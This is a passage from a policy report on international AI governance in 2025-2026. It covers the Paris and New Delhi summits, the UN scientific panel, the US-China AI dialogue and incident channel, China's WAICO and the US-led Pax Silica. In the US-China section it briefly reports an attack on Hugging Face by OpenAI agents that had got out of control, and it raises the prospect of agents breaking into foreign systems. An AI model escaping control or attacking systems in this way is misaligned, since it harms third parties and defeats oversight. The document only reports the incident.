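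Bessent described the promise in two ways. He said humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Both go beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because a person who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved but may not be in control. American delegates in Geneva were more cautious than Bessent. According to the Ukrainian summary, they told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control, and they continued to oppose a binding treaty.

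## The Paris and New Delhi summits, the United Nations and US–China talks

Outside the military field, China has joined most of the broad AI agreements since the Seoul summit. It signed the Paris statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, and it supports two new UN bodies. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The United States has been less predictable. It refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

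### Paris, February 2025

France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. Fifty-eight states signed the closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. News reports that gave totals of 60 or more probably included signatories that are not states, such as the European Commission and the African Union Commission.

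China signed, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that his country was willing to work with others on AI development and security. Other signatories include Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free. Thirty-one of the 58 states belong to the OECD.

About twice as many states signed in Paris as the 27 behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but much of the increase came from EU members being listed individually. Twenty-one of the Seoul signatories signed again in Paris, joined by 37 states that had not signed in Seoul. Twenty-two of those 37 are EU members that had been represented in Seoul only by the EU's signature. The other 15 include Brazil and China, which had signed at Bletchley, so 13 states outside the EU were new to the main summit texts. Most of these 13, such as Senegal, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay, are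 neither rich nor central to AI development.

Six Seoul signatories did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

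The United States issued no comparable explanation. The closest was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and told other governments not to cooperate with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, which most listeners took to mean China. His complaint about regulation fits the statement only loosely, since the statement regulates nothing. But it does commit its signatories to inclusive and environmentally sustainable AI and to stronger international coordination, all goals that the new administration disliked.

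### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, and published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026 with endorsements from 86 states and two international organisations. A few more governments joined over the following days, bringing the total to just above 90. It was the first summit text since Bletchley that China, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed.

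The United States endorsed the declaration while still opposing international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions were compatible because the declaration governs very little. It covers access to computing power and data, skills, AI for science, energy efficiency and economic growth, and its practical projects are voluntary.

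China signed both the Paris and New Delhi texts. The United States signed only the second, so China's presence can't explain the US refusal in Paris. The content of the Paris text is a better explanation. Britain's refusal is harder to understand on its stated grounds, because the New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance or national security, and Britain signed it. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times. That may be a coincidence, but its wish to stay close to Washington probably played a part.

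### What the later texts say about safety

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 28 | 27 | 58 | 86 at publication |
| China | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Endorsed |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Declined | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Declined | Endorsed |
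| Severe risks from advanced models | Agreed to identify shared risks | Planned joint proposals on thresholds | Noted the earlier voluntary commitments | General language on secure and robust AI |

The Seoul ministers had named specific dangers, but the Paris statement has only a short passage on safety. Its signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They say nothing specific about weapons or loss of control.

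In New Delhi, governments described secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefit. They emphasized voluntary, industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. A government could endorse these positions without believing that advanced AI poses any severe risk.

The shift dismayed some people in the field, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Defenders could answer that most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and that jobs, electricity and access to computing power matter more to their citizens. That is a fair reason to widen the agenda, but it does not explain why the part on severe risks had to shrink, since a long declaration has room for both.

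### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The Seoul ministers had planned proposals on risk thresholds, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains them, and the governments never produced a joint set.

The idea survived in a different form, with each company applying it individually, as developers had promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley, counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically describe a dangerous capability, the tests for it, and the safeguards the company will add if a model has it.

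Some lawmakers have since made part of this compulsory. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the EU, companies can use the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they should define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable.

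In all these cases the developer still sets the threshold. The Seoul ministers instead envisaged governments agreeing on when a risk becomes severe. Currently, two companies can set different thresholds, and a company outside these jurisdictions may set none.

The network of AI safety institutes could have taken over the job of agreeing on how much of a capability is too much, but it has concentrated on how to measure capabilities. The companies' summit pledges also shifted away from severe risks. In New Delhi, leading developers made useful promises to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings.

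### Did wider membership weaken the commitments?

The group of 27 that left out China planned joint thresholds, while the two much larger groups that included China did not mention them. This pattern suggests a trade-off between broad membership and specific commitments, but the order of events and the behaviour of the smaller groups point mostly to other causes.

France had shifted the focus of the Paris summit well before any country signed its statement, renaming it an "action" summit and giving most of the programme to innovation, work, the environment and public-interest AI. Governments were also competing harder for AI investment by then, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. The Biden administration, which had backed the Seoul statement, left office three weeks before the Paris summit.

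There is no sign that China or the other newcomers asked to drop the thresholds. In Paris, CnAISDA, China's counterpart to a safety institute, called for early warning thresholds. Chinese officials might still have objected to a joint text, but nobody seems to have offered them one.

The safety institute network is the best evidence against a trade-off between wide membership and stronger commitments. It still consists of its ten founders, without China, and it has produced no thresholds either. If wide membership were the main obstacle, the network should have continued that work. The 21 governments that signed in both Seoul and Paris could also have issued a stronger statement separately but did not.

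Coalitions with mixed membership can also make real commitments. France used the Paris summit to launch Current AI, a foundation for public-interest data and tools with an endowment of $400 million. Its government backers include Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria as well as Germany and Switzerland. This funding is a firmer commitment than anything in the Seoul statement, although it pays for datasets and software, which are much less contentious than limits on dangerous models.

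Broad membership probably did weaken the New Delhi declaration. A declaration that both the United States and China will endorse has to leave out whatever either of them rejects, and the United States would almost certainly have rejected joint thresholds or anything else that looked like global governance. India got its long list of endorsers by leaving such things out. But the United States, the most likely objector, was also a founding member of the narrow coalitions, so limiting membership to Western allies would not have solved the problem. In Paris, the wider membership seems to have had little to do with the weaker text.

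### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

No summit host can restrict membership in the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

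The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Governments therefore hold no seats on it. The resolution sets out how the members are chosen:

1. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates.
2. He draws up a list of 40, weighing expertise, gender and geographical balance. No more than two people may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.
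3. Candidates disclose any conflicts of interest.
4. The General Assembly appoints the members on the list.

More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The list included two Americans and two Chinese, the most the rules allow from any one country.

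The American representative told the Assembly that the panel was a serious overreach and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Kratsios had made the same argument at the Security Council the previous September, when he rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The objection seems out of proportion to the panel's powers. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it can't inspect models or set rules. Washington seems to fear what such a body might lead to, much as the UN's climate science panel came before binding climate treaties.

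The vote of 117 to 2 overstates support among UN members, because about 70 of the 193 did not vote. Even so, the 118 states that belonged to none of the seven leading AI initiatives, by the count of the UN's advisory body, could vote on the panel, and any of their citizens could apply to join it.

The Global Dialogue is a meeting for governments, but companies, researchers and civil society also take part. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country, and under this rule the co-chairs came from Estonia and El Salvador. The first session met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. The second is due in New York in 2027.

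The resolution provides for a co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session, which no government has to accept, rather than a declaration for governments to adopt. The co-chairs are then to consult member states on any common understandings, which would feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. States can attend without endorsing the summary, which makes it easier for them to take part but also means that universal attendance in Geneva is not evidence of agreement.

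China likes this arrangement and regularly says that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. China and the United States each have one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but China can usually expect more sympathy there, from developing countries, than at a summit of Western allies.

### The US–China channel

The Trump administration rejected a role for the UN but opened its own talks with Beijing. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI.

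US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng worked out more details on 20 September, the Sunday before Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors. He gave the example of a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had got out of control, and held OpenAI's management responsible.

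Expectations were low when the summit began. On 24 September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The White House published the results late the next evening. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they consisted of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the talks are not confined to hypothetical systems that surpass humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence".

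Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is therefore better confirmed than most of what the leaders have said about AI since.

China presents its bilateral talks with the United States as part of a global system, while the United States presents them as something it can do without one. On the US side, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the White House announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should have the central role before saying that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service.

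Bessent described the plan again on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

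The plan to compare testing methods overlaps with the work of the safety institute network, to which China does not belong. If Bessent's plan goes ahead, the United States will discuss testing directly with China, though it has been unwilling to do so with China and American allies together. Britain, Japan and the EU would not take part.

Most details of how the channel would work are still missing. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what kind of notice each side would give. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese system, officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident, whether to admit it, and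 whom to call. There is no public answer on whether the attack on Hugging Face would have justified using the channel.

The Chinese side said less about the timetable. On 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the questioner to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 later reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It counted the September talks between He and Bessent as the first round, although the two governments had already met on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. None of these accounts includes a result from the November round.

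### "Minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The site is an aggregator and its article reads like a translation, so the exact phrase is uncertain.

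Better sources support the general idea. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation of AI for safety and would work on it together, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. It was also a change from September, when he had wanted to leave things as they were.

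The Chinese account is more cautious. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency, reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report did not mention guardrails or claim that Trump had accepted Xi's proposal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. That pledge is compatible with Trump's version but commits neither side to rules.

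| | Trump's account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders agreed | To develop joint guardrails | To cooperate more on AI |
| Purpose | Safety, because the technology "may be too super" | Guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control |
| Form | Moderate regulation, undefined | Communication and coordination |
| Timetable | None given | None given |

No joint text settles the difference. When CNA and The Straits Times published their reports, the White House had not released its own readout of the meeting. The written statements also omit a separate promise on military AI that Bessent announced the next day, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when officials would negotiate them or how the two countries would apply them. It is also unknown whether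 the guardrails would bind companies as well as the two governments, and whether other states could join.

Trump's other remarks that week make a demanding agreement unlikely. He told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A two-country deal might not count as globalist, since no international body would run it, but he also objected to anything that would stifle the technology. An agreement consistent with all his statements would probably cover, at most, a short list of things that both governments already want to prevent, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

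Safety talks also face practical obstacles. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over chips allegedly diverted to China, and the infighting it had exposed in Washington, had probably reduced the chances of safety talks. Guo thought Chinese officials no longer knew whom they could talk to.

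The US–China talks are not yet a coalition in the sense used for the other groups, because the two governments have adopted no common document. If they do adopt one, it will have the narrowest membership of any AI agreement and will include China, which the Seoul leaders left out. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the other members are unlikely to have much say in what Trump and Xi decide there.

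## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica

China and the United States were each bringing other states into their own AI groups in 2026 while arranging bilateral talks. On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the number of signatories later rose to 38. The United States had launched Pax Silica seven months earlier to secure the minerals, chips and computing power that AI depends on. Both groups admit governments that are not democracies, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

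### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai agreement

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a statement of principles, with no members, staff or budget. In the text it later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) asks governments to give equal weight to development and security, and to build open, fair and effective governance through dialogue. China also opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, a complaint its officials have repeated since. It supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework.

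On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese Premier Li Qiang then proposed an institution outside the UN and published a 13-point action plan on AI governance. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

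For almost a year, no government publicly announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reports that Xi promoted the idea again at the APEC summit in autumn 2025, and that China and Zambia formed a group at UN headquarters to help countries build AI capacity. Then 29 governments signed the treaty on a single day. AI Central infers that much bilateral diplomacy had happened in private. That seems right, because Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to sign, and governments rarely do that for a treaty they have just seen.

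UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present the organisation as global, but it did not make WAICO a UN body.

The Global Partnership on AI has brought governments together since 2020, so the headline's claim that WAICO is the first can be correct only if "organization" means a body with its own founding treaty.

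### The 38 signatories

The accounts of the July signing that name countries do not list them all. Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counted a further ten African and twelve Asian states. With China, the total is 29.

Other accounts fill in some of the names. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its own six members that signed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names the most senior guests, and AI Central adds several African and Asian founders. Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*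 (2026). Together these sources identify 26 of the 38:

- Europe: Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia
- Asia and the Middle East: Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam
- Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo
- Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica and Venezuela

Singapore sometimes appears on lists of members as well. None of the accounts above names it, so the counts below leave it out.

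None of the 26 belongs to the OECD. Brazil is formally a US ally under the Rio Treaty, but the United States has no comparable pact with most of the others. Freedom House rates Brazil, South Africa and Dominica Free, but none of the other large states on the list. The Seoul leaders' list is nearly the reverse, with nine of its ten states passing all three tests for a Western-allied democracy.

WAICO also includes the large democracies Brazil and South Africa, as well as Indonesia and Kenya, which are rated Partly Free but hold competitive elections. Brazil and Indonesia are also in talks to join the OECD, so they evidently don't regard WAICO as a substitute for Western organisations.

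### How states join and what WAICO is for

Joining has been quick. Of the eight states that signed on 30 and 31 July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Ambassadors in Beijing signed for five others, and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. An OECD applicant, by comparison, faces years of reviews before members decide whether to invite it.

The agreement also appears to contain no values test. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes participation as open, without conditions tied to a country's political system or values. An Iranian newspaper has an interest in stressing this, but the membership supports the claim, since no plausible test of democratic values would admit both Brazil and Belarus. The Chinese ministry's summary mentions only general commitments to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, take a "people-centered" approach,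 and work to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

The organisation's functions are mostly cooperative. RCC lists harmonising technical standards, making different systems compatible, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk, a Russian business news site, adds exchanging technology and experience, conducting joint research and education, coordinating national strategies, and using AI in industry and medicine. Klerk also reports that WAICO treats the UN as the central forum.

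WAICO could probably have the most influence through technical standards, even if it never passes a binding rule. If 38 governments adopt compatible standards, companies that already meet them will find it easier to sell in all 38 countries, and Chinese companies would be well placed to do so.

China founded the organisation, hosts it and is its depositary (the government that keeps the official text and records who has joined). The ministry's summary does not cover how members vote, how much each pays, or whether a majority can bind the rest. These rules matter as much as the entry rule, because an organisation open to every state can still be controlled by its largest funder, or achieve very little if every state has a veto.

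At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a Xinhua report in The Independent (Uganda). He also promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional bodies such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country. The pledges are China's rather than WAICO's, so Beijing can decide who benefits.

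### Ratification and the first summit

The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. So, as with the Council of Europe's convention, fewer states had accepted legal obligations by then than had signed.

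Russia followed within two weeks. Its government accepted the agreement by decree, the newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree. The date more likely belongs to the decree, because Russian government decrees usually take effect about a week after publication. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement was in force by the end of November.

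WAICO nevertheless held its first summit that month, in Beijing according to the Tehran Times, although its headquarters are to be in Shanghai. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other members liked the idea. An Iranian foreign ministry official told the meeting that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", Iran's usual term for sanctions, widen the gap between countries. He also condemned what he described as the use of AI by the United States and Israel in their war against Iran.

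Such speeches could make WAICO membership uncomfortable for countries that also work closely with the United States. But one delegation's remarks are not the organisation's position, and the Iranian account includes no joint declaration from the summit.

### How Guey and colleagues place WAICO

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. They scored each on how widely it admits members, how complete its institutions are, and what it emphasises.

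The third score is an index of orientation. The researchers gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and then combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative orientation score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act has the lowest possible score, (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2, because it received 0 for each of the first three principles and 1 for each of the other two.

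Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Formalisation runs from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five features: a published charter, permanent staff, dedicated funding, rules for making decisions, and a clear membership list.

| Agreement or body | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
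| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral body combines universal membership, the absence of a values test and an agenda built around development, as WAICO would. The only other entry in the same part of their chart is China's 2023 initiative, which is a statement rather than an organisation.

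The study also scored each text from 0 to 2 on how far it emphasises closing the gap between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western or like-minded agreements scored 2, and six of them scored 0. Six of the other seven agreements scored 2. This is the study's most persuasive result, because it supports a complaint that developing countries often make and does not depend on how the orientation index is added up.

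The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3. A text that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1, which is UNESCO's score. A positive score therefore does not prove that a text neglects human rights, and zero is not a neutral midpoint.

UNESCO's recommendation weakens the claim that WAICO's position on the chart was empty. It has universal membership, top marks for development and a score only half a point below that of China's 2023 initiative. Whether it belongs in the same corner as WAICO depends on where the boundary is drawn. UNESCO bases its text on human rights, which is a fair reason to place it apart from WAICO, but the claim then rests more on that difference than on the scores.

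They acknowledge other limits. They did not test whether separate coders would reach the same scores, and they chose 15 cases although an earlier study had counted more than 100. WAICO's scores also come from statements of intent, whereas those for several other cases come from negotiated legal texts. Some scores are already out of date. WAICO now has a signed agreement and a list of founding members, so it should get at least 2 for formalisation.

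The study describes three things WAICO could become: a competitor to the Western clubs, built by states unhappy with them; a complement to the United Nations; or a place where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere. Guey and colleagues think the third fits the evidence best and call it "a caucus with an address". The functions in the agreement, as RCC and Klerk report them, are compatible with that reading, although the work on technical standards goes a little beyond it.

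### Did the predictions hold?

Guey and colleagues set out three expectations so that others could check their argument once WAICO's members were known. They expected its membership to lean towards developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and its founding arrangements to impose no political or values-based condition. They also expected few of its members to belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which ties its work to shared democratic values.

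The partnership now has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Only two of those countries, Brazil and Serbia, are among the 26 WAICO members identified above. The other AI coalitions also overlap only slightly with WAICO.

| Coalition | States in it | Identified WAICO members |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 at signing | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya |
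| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Indonesia, Kenya |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9, plus the EU | Kenya |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46, plus the EU | Brazil, Serbia |
| Council of Europe convention | 20, plus the EU | Georgia |

The counts in the last column are minimums because twelve WAICO members remain unidentified: seven African founders, four Asian founders and the 38th signatory. Even if Nigeria, Rwanda, four Asian governments and the 38th signatory had all been in Seoul, the overlap with the Ministerial Statement would rise only to nine of 27. The true figure is probably much closer to two, since reporters would hardly have overlooked Japan or India joining WAICO.

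All three expectations therefore hold so far, though the one about entry conditions relies on China's and Iran's descriptions of the agreement. The lean towards developing countries is especially clear. African countries make up at least 13 of WAICO's 38 states, compared with only three of the 27 in the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

These were fairly safe predictions, however. China had been presenting WAICO as an organisation for the Global South for a year, and reports of which regions it had invited were circulating when the researchers wrote. A small overlap in membership with the Global Partnership could result from states choosing for themselves which to join, with none shut out of WAICO, as the researchers expected. But it could also result from exclusion by the Western side, since many WAICO members would have struggled to enter the partnership.

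Kenya, Georgia and Serbia are exceptions. None of them seems to have regarded membership on one side as a reason to avoid the other. Kenya belongs to the safety institute network and is due to host the next summit on military AI, and it has also joined WAICO. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention, whose parties can veto an applicant, and an agreement with no apparent values test. Serbia hosted the Global Partnership's ministerial meeting in 2024.

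### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its founding declaration is not binding, and the State Department coordinates its work.

Pax Silica aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on countries that could cut them off, chiefly China. Members cooperate on each stage of production: mining and refining minerals, making chips, generating energy, and building data centres and the networks that connect them. They map supply chains, look for joint investments, and protect sensitive technology. In early 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and minerals.

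Pax Silica therefore doesn't govern AI the way the Seoul texts or the Council of Europe's convention do. It sets no limits on what models may do and gives people no right to complain about automated decisions. It can still affect governance indirectly, because a government without chips and electricity has little say over how companies develop advanced models.

Seven states signed at the launch: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India joined in February, after some commentators and opposition politicians there questioned its absence from the first group. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. The EU, Germany and Greece signed on 23 June, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal signed on 26 June. Italy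 signed on 31 July.

The total is 26 states and the EU, counting the Netherlands, which takes part as a "non-signing partner". Estonia may be a 27th state, since it appears as both an observer and a signatory. Canada and Taiwan are observers.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Organisation with its own treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Led by | China | United States |
| Main subjects | Access, training, technical standards | Minerals, chips, energy, data centres |
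| Entry | Open to any state, as China describes it | In practice, by US invitation |
| Size in November 2026 | 38 signatories | 26 states and the EU |
| OECD members | None identified | 16 |

Sixteen of Pax Silica's 26 states are OECD members, and about 18 are rated Free. Twenty are the United States or its treaty allies, or 14 without the six Latin American members, whose only alliance treaty with the United States is the Rio Treaty. Fifteen states meet all three criteria, so Western-allied democracies are a majority, but a much smaller one than on the Seoul leaders' list.

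Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan are the clearest exceptions. Freedom House rates all three Not Free, and none is a US treaty ally by the strict definition or a member of the OECD. India and Singapore are not rated Free either, and neither is a treaty ally by that definition or an OECD member.

These members' assets explain their inclusion better than shared values do. The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, Kazakhstan has minerals, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. This is what Guey and colleagues call a capability gate. China refines more rare earths than any other country and would easily pass it, yet is not a member, so there is also a test of political alignment, though it is looser than requiring democracy.

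Membership has been contentious in some of these countries. In the Philippines, the plan includes an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. Farmers' and environmental groups objected to the loss of land and to more mining. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, denied asking for immunity and said the aim was to give investors legal certainty. In the EU, the dispute was over whether joining would leave it less free to set export controls.

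The United States has also promoted joint texts on AI. In June 2026, 35 states backed a statement on the opportunities of AI, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026). More states backed it than had joined Pax Silica, which suggests that some governments were willing to endorse American ideas about AI without joining the supply-chain group. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November had only ten signatories.

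### Rival blocs?

Western experts cited by the Ukrainian service regard WAICO as a possible counterweight to Pax Silica, though the service notes that WAICO deals with regulation and training, and Pax Silica with chips and computing equipment. China is unlikely to have conceived WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, because Li Qiang proposed it almost five months before the American launch. By the time 29 states signed on to WAICO, however, both governments were recruiting members, and on 1 August a US envoy invited Bangladesh to join Pax Silica.

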